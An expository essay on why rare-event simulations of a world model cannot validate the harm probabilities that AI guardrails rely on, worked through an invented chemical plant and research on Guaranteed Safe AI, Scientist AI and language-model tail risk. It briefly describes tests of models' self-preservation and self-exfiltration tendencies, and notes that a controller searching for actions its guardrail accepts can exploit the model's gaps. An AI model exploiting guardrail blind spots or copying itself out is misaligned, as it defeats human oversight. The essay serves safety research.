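# Why a world model's own simulations cannot validate its harm probabilities

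## World models, harm probabilities and rare-event simulation

A world model is a model, usually learned from data, that gives probabilities for what happens after an action or event. Weather forecasters run one every day. In AI safety, part of the interest in world models comes from their use in guardrails. A guardrail is a component that uses a world model to estimate how likely an AI system's proposed action is to cause a catastrophe, and blocks the action if the probability exceeds a threshold. These probabilities are small, because nobody would knowingly run a system with a large daily chance of disaster, and engineers have good methods for computing small probabilities from a model. But those methods assume the model is correct, so if it leaves out the way a disaster would really happen, they will produce a precise estimate that is far too low.

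The example from here on is an invented chemical plant run by an automated controller, and its numbers stay fixed. One trial is one day of operation. The harm event, the outcome whose probability is in question, is a toxic release, which either happens on a given day or does not. The *model probability* is the probability of a release if the plant behaved exactly as the world model describes. The *real probability* is the probability of a release in the actual plant with the controller running it.

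Engineers distinguish two checks on these probabilities, verification and validation. Verification means checking that a computation gives the right answer for the model as written. If a programmer drops a factor of ten, verification should catch it. Validation means checking that the model describes the real system well enough for its intended use. If the plant's valves stick more often than the model allows, the model can fail validation even when the code has no errors. A model good enough for scheduling the plant's deliveries may be useless for estimating the chance of a release, because the rare days that determine that chance hardly affect deliveries.

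### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of safety approaches built on a world model. It starts from the limits of testing. Red-teamers, who try to make a system misbehave, can find failures, but a search that finds none does not quantify the risk. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Testing does sometimes support an estimate. For example, a million miles of autonomous driving without an intervention is some evidence that the failure rate is below about one per million miles. But that estimate holds only while road conditions stay the same, and human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them. Catastrophes are harder still to measure, because nobody can run the trials and count the disasters.

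Dalrymple and colleagues propose a framework with three parts besides the AI itself. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. For the plant, it might cap the daily probability of a toxic release. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The world model allows the specification to cover outcomes. Without one, a verifier can check that the controller never opens a certain valve above a certain pressure, but it cannot check that nobody breathes the gas.

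The strongest certificate is a proof that covers every input. The next strongest is a sound upper bound on the probability of violating the specification. If neither is achievable, Dalrymple and colleagues accept an estimate of such a bound that converges as computing time grows. A harm probability from simulation is closest to this third kind.

The definition from Dalrymple and colleagues also requires the world model to cover every future effect of the system and its environment that bears on the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. Engineers have written adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers, where they know or control the operating environment. For systems that deal with human users or the world economy, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that machine learning will often have to supply the model, and they warn that many learning methods are prone to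 being confidently wrong in novel situations. They rank world models by how much safety each sort would give, and place an opaque trained simulator near the bottom. For human behaviour, they suggest that the model list things a person might do, without probabilities, and that the verifier check the specification against each, though this covers only the actions the modeller thought to include.

One objection is that the world is too complex to model this well. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model can represent its own uncertainty. For example, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, then a policy that provably meets the specification over n steps of the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. The arithmetic is correct, but somebody has to supply ε. They also argue that if AI systems can become powerful enough to carry out complicated dangerous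 plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That may be true, but it does not show that the model inside a particular guardrail is accurate. Their best reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets people inspect them.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote that proposal, has since founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit built around a related design called Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. Scientist AI centres on a Predictor, which takes a statement in ordinary language and returns a probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, with an answer of 0.05.

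Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the formal account in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They aim to train the Predictor to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities obtained by updating a prior on a fixed dataset. The dataset records most text as claims that somebody made, so the Predictor can learn from a claim without treating it as true. Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. Both measures are meant to keep the Predictor from having goals of its own, which could bias its harm estimates.

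The same Predictor supplies the guardrail. Before the surrounding code releases an answer or takes an action, it queries the Predictor for the probability of certain listed harms, both if it goes ahead and if it abstains. Bengio and colleagues compare the two as log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p); for small probabilities, the difference mainly reflects how many times more likely the harm becomes. If going ahead raises the log-odds by more than a threshold, the code withholds the answer. LawZero illustrates this with a query about whether certain steps would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of success. It then gives a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause a listed harm, so the user receives only the output "noprediction".

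A guardrail of this sort is only as good as its harm estimates. Bengio and colleagues write P_n for the posterior given a dataset of n examples, and P* for the unknown process that generates the data. Their safety theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, with danger assessed under P_n. They call whether P_n recognizes the relevant hazards "a separate, credible question not settled by our theorems". The gap between P_n and P* is the gap between model probability and real probability. The safety case in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also excludes one-off honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, and larger agentic systems built on top of the Predictor.

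In late 2026 Scientist AI is still under construction. The July paper lists requirements for converting raw text into the dataset Scientist AI needs, but it does not give a finished algorithm. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to CAD $300 million for development. In November Be Giant reported plans to demonstrate the first working products in 2027, which would first serve as a guardrail for other companies' systems, such as Claude and Gemini.

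### The plant's model and the cost of plain simulation

Suppose the plant's guardrail needs the daily probability of a toxic release. In the world model, a release comes at the end of a sequence. Something disturbs the process on 5% of days. The controller usually settles it, but with probability 0.05 the pressure goes over the alarm limit. The pressure then has a 0.04 probability of climbing until the relief system engages. Once engaged, the relief system has a 0.01 probability of failing to cope, in which case toxic gas escapes.

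| Level | Probability, given the level before | Probability per day |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Pressure over the alarm limit | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Relief system engaged | 0.04 | 0.0001 |
| Toxic release | 0.01 | 0.000001 |

The model probability is therefore 10⁻⁶ a day, or one release in about 2,700 years. In this example it is the product of four numbers, but a realistic world model doesn't list such numbers. It is a program that simulates a day at the plant from random inputs, and someone has to run it to get a probability.

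The plain method is to simulate many days and count the releases. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, work out what this costs. If each of N independent runs contains a release with probability p, the fraction of runs with a release has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/N. Dividing the standard deviation by p gives the relative error, √((1 − p)/(Np)), which for small p is very nearly 1/√(Np). Turning this around, a relative error of e takes about

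N = 1/(p e²)

runs. Nothing else enters the formula, which is the great merit of the method: it makes no difference how many variables the model has, or how oddly the bad days lie among the good ones. The trouble is the p in the denominator. For p = 10⁻⁶ and a relative error of 10%, N is 100 million simulated days, of which about 100 will contain a release. If one simulated day takes one second to compute, a single processor needs more than three years.

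With only 100,000 simulated days, there will be no releases about nine times in ten, and the estimated probability of a release will then be zero.

### Multilevel splitting and importance sampling

Rare-event simulation refers to sampling methods that estimate very small model probabilities with far fewer runs. Beck and Zuev define rare events as events with low probability "according to a probability model", so the definition itself depends on a model. One such method is multilevel splitting, which they trace back to Kahn and Harris. It uses a nested series of intermediate events, estimates the probability of getting from each to the next, and multiplies those probabilities. The plant's four levels can serve as the intermediate events because, in the model, every release passes through all of them in order.

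An analyst first simulates 16,100 days (the number is explained below), each beginning from a normal state. About 805 of them, or 5%, run into a disturbance. The analyst saves the complete state of the simulated plant at the moment each disturbance begins, discards the uneventful days, and starts 20 new runs from each saved state, with fresh random inputs from then on. About 805 of these 16,100 new runs exceed the alarm limit. The analyst saves their states as they cross it and again starts 20 runs from each. About 644 of these reach the relief system, so the next stage needs 25 runs from each saved state to total 16,100. About 161 of those end in a release. The estimated probability of a release is the product of the observed fractions, 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.04 × 0.01, which is 10⁻⁶.

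In the last batch, a release happens in one run out of a hundred, far more often than on an ordinary simulated day. This does not distort the estimate, because the earlier fractions account for how unlikely it was to get that far. No batch has to produce a one-in-a-million event, since the least likely step has a probability of 1%.

The accuracy follows from the formula for plain simulation. A fraction that estimates p_i from N runs has a squared relative error of (1 − p_i)/(p_i N). If the levels are statistically independent, which is an idealization, the squared relative errors of the four fractions add up, to a good approximation, to the squared relative error of their product:

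(19 + 19 + 24 + 99)/N = 161/N.

A relative error of 10% means a squared relative error of 0.01, so N has to be about 16,100 per level. The total is 64,400 runs, compared with 100 million, and takes about 18 hours at one second per run. More than half of the error comes from the final step, which has a probability of 0.01. Adding a level partway through that step would further reduce the number of runs needed.

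Real applications usually do somewhat worse than this, because runs that branch from the same saved state are similar, so they provide less information than independent runs. Beck and Zuev allow for correlation between runs in their figures for subset simulation, a close relative of splitting. In subset simulation, the program sets the levels as it goes, so that about one run in ten passes each of them, and it generates new runs by making small random changes to old ones. For a probability of 10⁻⁶, they find that subset simulation needs about 800 times fewer samples than plain simulation, compared with an idealized reduction of about 1,550 times for the plant.

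As events get rarer, the computation needed for plain simulation grows in proportion to 1/p, while for subset simulation it grows roughly as the square of the logarithm of 1/p. Going from one in a million to one in a billion multiplies the computation by 1,000 for plain simulation and by a little over two for subset simulation. So a very small probability from a world model is not a sign that somebody computed it carelessly.

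Importance sampling estimates the same probability by drawing the program's random inputs from an altered distribution that makes harm more common. Each run that ends in harm is weighted by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the altered plant passes from each level to the next with probability one half. One run in 16 then ends in a release, each such run has the weight 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.08 × 0.02 = 0.000016, and the average over all runs is again 10⁻⁶. About 1,500 runs would bring the relative error down to 10%. Choosing the altered distribution is rarely this easy. It must give some probability to every harmful run that the original allows, or the estimate will miss part of the probability. Beck and Zuev show that the best possible choice is the original distribution restricted to harmful runs, from which a single sample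 would give the exact answer, but constructing it requires already knowing the harm probability. A bad choice may produce no harmful runs at all, or weights so uneven that the estimate is worthless, and good choices are hard to find when the model has many random inputs.

### What the plant's model leaves out

All four probabilities in the plant's world model match the real plant. But on one day in 10,000, a maintenance error disables both the alarm and the relief system and causes a release, with no earlier disturbance and without passing through the other levels. The world model does not include this error. The error is a missing mechanism, which is a real way for the harm to happen that the world model omits or makes far too unlikely.

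The real probability of a release is therefore about 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁶, or 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ a day, which is 101 times the model's probability. This means about one release every 27 years, rather than the model's one every 2,700, and about 99% of releases come from maintenance. If the guardrail's threshold lies anywhere between the two probabilities, the guardrail will wrongly let the controller run the plant.

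Engineers allow for uncertainty about their models. Beck and Zuev put a probability distribution on uncertain parameters, such as a valve's failure rate, and sample them together with the random inputs, so that the resulting probability accounts for that uncertainty. They distinguish this parametric uncertainty from the effects of behaviour that the model does not capture. The maintenance error is an example of such behaviour. The plant's model has no parameter for it, so no setting of the parameters will produce it.

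## What a rare-event simulation can and cannot confirm

Splitting and importance sampling both depend on how they are set up, and a poor choice can give a wrong answer with no visible sign of trouble. The standard checks are good at finding such mistakes. But they only test whether the plant's figure of 10⁻⁶ is right for the world model, so they can't detect that the model omits the maintenance error.

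### Checks on the computation

| Check | What the analyst does | Numerical fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval | Works out the sampling error from the runs themselves | Too few runs |
| Repeated runs | Repeats the whole computation with fresh random numbers | Sampling error larger than the interval allows |
| Different levels | Moves, adds or drops intermediate events | Levels that some harmful runs bypass |
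| Second method | Estimates the same probability by importance sampling as well as splitting | A fault peculiar to one method, such as wildly uneven weights |
| Test problem | Runs the code on a model with a known answer | Programming errors and systematic bias |

With 64,400 splitting runs, the plant's estimate has a relative error of 10%, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. The usual formula for the interval fails when no run contains a release, because it gives an estimate of zero with an error of zero. Beck and Zuev describe a Bayesian version that avoids this problem, which starts by treating all values of the probability as equally likely. After h harmful runs out of N, the probability has a beta distribution with parameters h + 1 and N − h + 1. If 100,000 plain simulated days contain no release, there is a 95% probability that the model probability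 is below about 3 × 10⁻⁵.

Repeating the computation tests the interval. If ten repeats scatter by 30% when the interval implied 10%, the runs were probably less independent than the analyst assumed, as happens when many of them branch from the same saved state. Repeats that all miss the same thing can still agree with each other, which makes that error harder to notice.

Suppose the programmers had put the maintenance error into the simulator at its true rate of one day in 10,000. The model probability would then be 1.01 × 10⁻⁴. The importance sampler described earlier gives each of the four steps a probability of one half but keeps maintenance errors at their true rate. Each repeat uses about 1,500 runs, so about six repeats in seven contain no maintenance error and give an estimate near 10⁻⁶. The seventh gives a much higher estimate. A day with a maintenance error and no disturbance has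 a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, more than 100,000 times the weight of an ordinary release, and a single such day raises the estimate to about 0.0013. The average over a great many repeats is correct, but an analyst who stops after three will probably see good agreement on a number that is 100 times too low.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, which estimates how often language models produce rare outputs. They point out that the effective sample size, a common diagnostic that falls when a few runs carry most of the weight, can stay high even when the sample misses whole ways for the event to happen, because it is computed only from the weights of the sampled runs. They also distrust the mean squared relative error, since an estimate that is far too low never scores worse than 1, while one that is ten times too high scores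 81. In one of their comparisons, the method appeared by this measure to help most on the event with the worst estimates, which had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰. They instead report how many orders of magnitude separate the estimate from the truth in 95% of repeats.

Splitting on the plant's four levels would also miss the maintenance days, because it discards days without a disturbance. Moving the alarm level would not reveal this omission, but removing the disturbance level would. Simulating 100,000 days without splitting or importance sampling would also reveal it, because those days would contain about ten releases, whereas a probability of 10⁻⁶ per day predicts 0.1. Agreement between splitting and importance sampling is therefore weaker evidence than it seems if the analyst designed both around the same idea of how accidents happen.

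For a test problem, the analyst can use the plant's table of four probabilities, whose product is exactly 10⁻⁶. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a harder problem, in which an image classifier misreads slightly altered handwritten digits, and ran enough plain simulation to know the answer. Ordinary subset simulation systematically overcounted the errors, even after a search for its best settings, and this would have been hard to see without the known answer. Their own version, which learns its levels from labelled examples, had a mean absolute error 400 to 500 times smaller.

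The plant's actual world model, which leaves out maintenance error, can pass all of these checks. The interval is narrow, the repeats agree, and both other levels and importance sampling give the same figure. 100,000 days of plain simulation will most likely contain no release, as expected if the probability is 10⁻⁶. The engineer can then be confident that 10⁻⁶ is the model probability.

### Why more runs cannot validate the model

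By the law of large numbers, the fraction of harmful runs in a plain simulation converges to the probability of harm under the model that generates the runs. The importance sampling estimate converges to the same value, provided the altered distribution covers every harmful run. Both results hold whatever the probability of harm is in the real plant.

Write p̂ for the estimate, p_M for the model probability and p_R for the real probability. Then

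p̂ − p_R = (p̂ − p_M) + (p_M − p_R).

The first bracket is the sampling error, which shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of runs. The second is the gap between model and reality, which does not depend on N. If the estimator is unbiased for p_M, the expected squared error is the variance of p̂ plus (p_M − p_R)², so more computing cannot reduce it below the square of the gap.

For the plant, the floor is high. The real probability is 101 × 10⁻⁶ a day, and more splitting runs do the following:

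| Runs | Computing time | 95% interval, per day | Distance from estimate to real probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64,400 | 18 hours | 0.8 to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 standard errors |
| 6.44 million | 75 days | 0.98 to 1.02 × 10⁻⁶ | 10,000 standard errors |
| 644 million | 20 years | 0.998 to 1.002 × 10⁻⁶ | 100,000 standard errors |

After 20 years, the estimate is still about 100 times too low, as it was after 18 hours. Only the interval has changed, and it now excludes the real probability even more firmly.

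It may still seem that a billion simulated days must count for something as evidence about the model. Bayes' theorem shows why they don't. Let M be the world model, and let A be the hypothesis that M is adequate, meaning for example that its harm probability is within a factor of two of the real one. Let D be the complete record of the simulated runs. The computer produces D from M and a stream of random numbers, and the random numbers come from a generator that has no connection with the plant. Once M is fixed, then, any particular record is exactly as probable whether or not M is adequate:

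P(D | M, A) = P(D | M, not A).

To update the odds that the model is adequate, one multiplies them by the ratio of these two probabilities:

P(A | M, D) / P(not A | M, D) = [P(D | M, A) / P(D | M, not A)] × P(A | M) / P(not A | M).

The ratio is 1, so the odds don't change. An engineer who thought the plant's model was 70% likely to be adequate before the simulation should still think so afterwards. The outcome of a day at the real plant, however, does depend on whether the model is adequate. A release is about 100 times as likely there as in the model, so seeing one would be strong evidence against the model.

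Simulation researchers have raised the same doubt about their own work. A group on modelling error at an NSF Simulation Workshop (2012) asked in its notes how anyone can know whether a rare-event probability of 10⁻⁷ is meaningful. The group was worried about tails, the ranges of extreme values where there is little or no data. A modeller usually picks a probability curve because it fits the bulk of the observations, and then has to assume that it also holds in the tails. The notes mention the financial crisis and the role of copulas in it, which are formulas for how several risks move together.

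The notes also state that searching a simulator for the best option tends to turn up errors in the simulator, because an option can look good either because it is good or because the simulator overestimates it. A controller that searches for actions its guardrail will accept does something similar, so the gap between model probability and real probability may be worse for the actions it chooses than for actions in general.

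### Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz on numerical models

The best-known philosophical statement of the problem comes from the earth sciences. In the early 1990s, American agencies were using numerical models to judge whether Yucca Mountain in Nevada could safely hold nuclear waste. The Department of Energy defined validation as determining that a model reflects the behaviour of the real world. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, replied that nobody can determine this for a model of a natural system, even in theory.

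They use "verification" to mean demonstrating that something is true, which is a stronger sense than engineers use. They argue that one can verify only closed systems in this sense, such as proofs in logic and mathematics, where nothing outside the system can interfere. A groundwater model is never closed. It needs values for the rock's properties at places where nobody has drilled, and it depends on many auxiliary assumptions, any of which may be wrong. If a prediction fails, it is often unclear which assumption caused the failure. A successful prediction is also hard to interpret, because two errors may have cancelled out, or a quite different model may predict the same thing.

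Oreskes and colleagues use a promise to illustrate why a true prediction does not show that the model behind it is true: "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." Finding the speaker at home revising the paper does not show that it is raining. Observations can still *confirm* a model, in the sense of making it more probable, and more numerous and varied observations confirm it more strongly. But this confirmation may not carry over to future conditions. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared the predictions of hydrological models with what later happened. None of the models had predicted the future accurately, and in several cases the modellers had tuned them on short records that did not cover the range of conditions that could occur.

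Engineers often use "verification" to include comparing a program's output with an exact mathematical solution. Oreskes and colleagues prefer to call this bench-marking. They consider it a critical step in writing the code, but a match between two solutions of the same equations doesn't show whether either corresponds to the physical world. All the numerical checks on the plant's estimate are bench-marking in this sense. In Oreskes and colleagues' terms, a rare-event simulation doesn't even confirm the model, because confirmation needs observations and the simulation provides none.

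Models are still useful for exploring "what if" questions and finding where more data would help most. In the plant's simulation, for example, halving the relief system's failure rate would halve the probability of a release, so it makes sense to test the relief valves.

The main later criticism is about what observations confirm. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, accepts that nobody can establish a model's assumptions with certainty and that past success does not guarantee future success, but objects to the idea of confirming "the model". Modellers usually know from the start that their model is false, since it simplifies and idealizes on purpose. If they still count a good fit in favour of the whole model, they may trust other outputs that the fit has no bearing on. Parker proposes testing whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. For repeated use, this means that people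 who use the model in a specified way, in specified circumstances, are very likely to achieve the purpose. One of Parker's examples is a storm-surge model that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use to predict whether the sea will pass a dangerous height in the next 48 hours, in a climate like today's.

Parker's version is more useful for judging a harm probability because evidence can support the claim that a model is adequate for a purpose. If validation meant proving a model true, no model would pass, and validation could not distinguish a careful model from a careless one. Adequacy is still a demanding standard here, because a record of good predictions on ordinary days is poor evidence about releases.

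### Experts who look at the runs

One reply to the circularity argument is that people do learn about a model by running it. An engineer who sees a tank drain uphill in a simulated accident will rightly stop trusting the program. *How to Build Valid and Credible Simulation Models* (Law, 2022) makes this kind of check a regular step. A model has "face validity" if people who know the system find the results consistent with how they think it should operate. Law distinguishes this from results validation, which compares the model's output with data from the existing system.

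The reply is correct, so the Bayesian argument needs a qualification. The argument treats M as fully known, but nobody can see everything that follows from a large program by reading it. A run can reveal a consequence of M that the engineer had not worked out and that conflicts with something the engineer already knew. The engineer can then reasonably lower the odds that M is adequate. But the evidence against M is the engineer's knowledge of tanks, so somebody who knew nothing about tanks could watch the same run and learn nothing about whether M was adequate.

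Inspecting runs is also a much better way to spot events that should not happen than to notice that events that should happen are missing. In the plant, the last batch of splitting runs contains about 161 simulated releases. They all look realistic because they all take the route through the four levels, which the model describes correctly. An expert could study every one without finding a fault, and would catch the problem only by asking why no release starts with maintenance.

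A written list of the model's assumptions is probably a better place to ask that question. Law recommends reviewing such a list point by point with the people who know the system before anyone writes the program. At one such meeting about a transportation system, the experts found that a significant percentage of the project sponsor's assumptions were wrong. Law also warns that an impressive 3-D animation can persuade people to accept an invalid model. A rare-event simulation carries some of the same danger because it produces hundreds of detailed simulated accidents.

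### Training a weather model without the strongest cyclones

A second reply applies to models learned from data. Programmers have to think of a mechanism to write it into a simulator, but a learned model may learn one from related data. A model trained on records from many plants might simulate maintenance errors even if the plant being simulated has never had one. Researchers can test whether this happens by removing a kind of event from the training data and seeing whether the model can still produce it.

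Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead. It makes longer forecasts by taking its own predictions as input. A gray swan is a physically possible weather event so rare that the historical record contains no example. Because there are no records of real gray swans to test forecasts against, Sun and colleagues made artificial ones by deleting storms from the model's training data.

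They started with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, for the years 1979 to 2015. They removed every sample in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This cut a quarter of the data, including nearly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5. To control for the smaller amount of data, they made a second set by removing a quarter of the samples at random while keeping all the strong storms. Two more sets left out strong storms from only one ocean basin, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They trained five networks on each of these four sets and on the full data, using different random starting weights, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

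The networks trained without strong tropical cyclones forecast global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the strongest cyclones about as well as the other networks did, but they failed to forecast how strong those cyclones would become. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 85 miles per hour within a day. Almost all the forecasts by the fully trained and control networks had its pressure falling below 970 hectopascals, the study's threshold for Category 5. Every forecast by the networks trained without strong cyclones had Lee weakening at first, and none went below 980 hectopascals in five days, so they predicted a moderate Category 3 storm. Across all 20 storms, none of these networks' forecasts reached the lowest pressure that occurred. The few that reached 970 hectopascals did so only because the computation had become unstable and was about to blow up, while the ordinary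 forecasts gave no sign that they were wrong.

The networks trained without strong storms from just one basin did much better. They predicted that every test storm in that basin would strengthen, and that the pressure in many of them would fall well below 970 hectopascals. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the networks trained without that basin's strong storms did about as well as the fully trained ones. So a learned model can apply a mechanism it learned in one place to another. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because the input data implicitly contain information about location.

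The deprived networks' training data still included plenty of very low pressures in mid-latitude storms, but these did not help. Sun and colleagues think this is because mid-latitude storms work differently from tropical cyclones. Tropical cyclones get their energy from the heat released as water vapour condenses, and their winds rise steadily as the pressure falls, while in mid-latitude storms the link between pressure and wind is much looser.

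This explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the results. The deprived networks' scores on everyday weather did not reveal the problem. A physical test of whether wind and pressure were in balance near the storm's centre did not reveal it either, because the fully trained networks also failed. Sun and colleagues could tell which networks had learned about intense tropical cyclones because they had real storms to compare with.

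They tested forecasts of a few days, a different task from estimating how often something happens. But they draw a conclusion about climate emulators, fast learned models that people hope to run for very long periods to count rare extremes. If an emulator cannot learn the strongest storms from weaker ones, the length of its training record still limits how accurate its statistics are, however long it runs. Rare-event simulation would not remove this limit. Applied to one of the deprived networks, it would presumably give a very precise estimate of the tiny probability that the network assigns to a Category 5 storm.

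The experiment covers one kind of extreme and one fairly old network, which Sun and colleagues chose partly because it took little compute to train. They expect other models that learn the same way to share the limitation, but they did not test any. Newer models have improved. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluates three recent probabilistic models on 178 tropical cyclones and finds that those in operational form beat a leading physics-based ensemble by a wider relative margin near cyclones than globally. Because that evaluation compared the forecasts of already trained models with weather records, it shows that they forecast cyclones well, but not what they would do with storms stronger than any in their training data.

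### When the simulated system is the real one

The argument from circularity assumes that the model and the real system differ, but sometimes they are the same. Suppose we want to know how often a language model produces a certain output when given a certain prompt. Language models choose their words partly at random, and anyone who runs the deployed version with the same settings and instructions draws from the same distribution as its users. Each sample is then a real trial, and the gap p_M − p_R is zero.

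Rare-event methods are useful here because dangerous outputs can be very rare and the number of users very large. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling. They sample from an unsafe version of the model, made by adjusting its internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often. Yang and colleagues alter the model's weights instead, which lets them reach rarer events. They don't need examples of the event to start, only a signal that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely.

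Yang and colleagues also found a way to check their answers. Their simplest event is that a given word appears within a few dozen words of the prompt "Once upon a time". At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. They add up the target word's probabilities at each step until it appears, then average this sum over many ordinary runs. The average equals the probability that the word appears. Every run contributes to it, even if the word never appears in that run. For example, the small model GPT-2 produces "Sorceress" within 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) with a probability of 6.12 × 10⁻⁵.

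They tested the method on 319 events, which also included combinations of words and profanity, using two small models. For 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, estimates from 128 samples were typically within a factor of about 15 of the reference value in 95% of repeats. That is rough, but plain sampling would almost never produce the event with so few samples. For accuracy within a factor of ten, the method needed a median of 5,670 times less computing than plain sampling, including the computing used to train the altered model. They note that nobody yet has reference probabilities precise enough to run the same test on realistic failures. Verification can therefore be hard even when validation is not an issue.

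Each of these probabilities is for a given prompt, and somebody has to decide which prompts to test. Angell and colleagues find that their estimates can show how sensitive a model is to small changes in its input, so a result for one prompt may not hold for similar prompts.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* measured the probability that a model would give a harmful response to each of a set of queries. It found from the riskiest queries that the logarithm of the highest risk followed a power law in the number of queries tested, so the researchers could extrapolate to many more. In tests of dangerous information, such as instructions for making harmful chemicals, they forecast from around 900 queries to as many as 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured risk. In multiple-choice tests of power-seeking, self-preservation and self-exfiltration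 (a model trying to copy itself elsewhere), forecasts of the worst query's risk had an average absolute error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for simpler methods.

The full paper of the same name, by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), also forecasts what fraction of queries will exceed a given level of risk, and its forecasts succeed even when no test query exceeded that level. A simpler method that assumes the risks follow a log-normal curve moderately underestimated the extremes and enormously underestimated the fraction of risky queries. This is a small, well-controlled example of the workshop's worry about tails. The researchers could tell which curve was better because they later measured the larger sets of queries. Their forecasts cover only more queries of the kind they tested, and users may well ask other kinds.

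Wang and colleagues make this assumption explicit. They estimate how often a language model will violate its safety policy across a population of users, a fraction η of whom are trying to make it misbehave. For η of at least 0.001, their estimates differ from reference values by 2.6% on average, although the reference values are uncertain by about 28%. But η is an input to the calculation. If nearly all violations come from hostile users, a tenfold error in η causes about a tenfold error in the estimate, which is far larger than 2.6%. They also assume a particular kind of attack. Before applying the method to another style of attack, they had to recalibrate it with labelled data, after which the error was 2.93%.

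Sampling can show how often a model writes instructions for making a toxin, but not how often somebody follows them, whether they work, or whether anyone gets hurt. Estimating the probabilities of those events again requires a world model, with the same gap as before.

The plant's controller is a mixed case. It is real software, so an analyst can feed it any set of sensor readings and measure directly how often it responds badly. But on a simulated day, the world model generates the readings. On a real day with a maintenance error, the alarm and relief system would both be disabled, and the controller would get readings that the simulation never produces.

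## Whether adding model uncertainty solves the problem

A world model that omits the maintenance error gives the plant a release probability of 10⁻⁶ a day, however many days an engineer simulates. One remedy is for a guardrail to keep many models, weight them by how well they fit the data, and use the plausible model that gives the highest harm probability. Another is to keep one model and compute the highest harm probability among all the distributions close to it. Either method gives an upper bound on the real probability if its assumptions hold. The main assumption in both cases is that reality is among the possibilities considered, and an engineer cannot check that mathematically.

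### A harm bound from many theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) introduces the idea with the example of a committee. Each member has a theory of the world. All the theories fit the data equally well and one is correct, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the chance of harm, the members who are wrong can outweigh the one who is right. If it uses the highest estimate instead, that estimate will be at least as high as the true probability. In practice some theories are more plausible than others, so the committee also needs a rule for whose estimates count.

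In the formal version, a theory consists of a probability distribution over observations and a probability of harm for each action and context. The learner assigns a prior probability to every theory on a list and updates by Bayes' rule, so a theory's posterior is proportional to its prior times the probability of the data under that theory.

Suppose that the observations are i.i.d. (independent draws from the same distribution) and that the true theory has a prior above zero. The posterior of the true theory then converges to 1. For each proposed action, the guardrail picks the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability. After enough observations, the true theory has the highest posterior, so another theory can only match its product by having a higher harm probability. From then on, the harm probability under the theory the guardrail picks is always at least as high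 as under the true one.

The result guarantees that N exists but does not give its size. Bengio and colleagues note that with each observation, the logarithm of the odds for the true theory against a rival grows on average by the relative entropy between them. Relative entropy is the logarithm of the ratio between an observation's probability under the true theory and its probability under the rival, averaged over data from the true distribution. If the plant's records show only whether each day had a release, the relative entropy between the true theory and the world model is about 0.00037 per day. At that rate, the odds for the true theory take about 34 years to grow by a factor of 100. They rise only when there is a release, so the guardrail would detect the maintenance error only through the accidents it is meant to prevent. Each release multiplies the odds by 101, while each quiet day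 slightly lowers them.

Real data are rarely i.i.d., partly because a controller that learns also changes what it observes. Without this assumption, the true theory's posterior need not approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall far. For any δ between 0 and 1, the posterior has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never dropping below δ times its prior. Bengio and colleagues explain this by treating 1 divided by the posterior as a share price that does not rise on average. An investor who buys at the start and sells if the price reaches 1/δ times its starting value therefore cannot expect a profit, so the chance of the price ever reaching that level is at most δ.

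They then define the set of plausible theories. Rank the theories from highest posterior to lowest. A theory belongs to the set if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. With α = 1, the set contains only the top theory, and lowering α lets in more. If

α < δ × (prior of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is in the set at all times, and

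real harm probability ≤ highest harm probability of any theory in the set.

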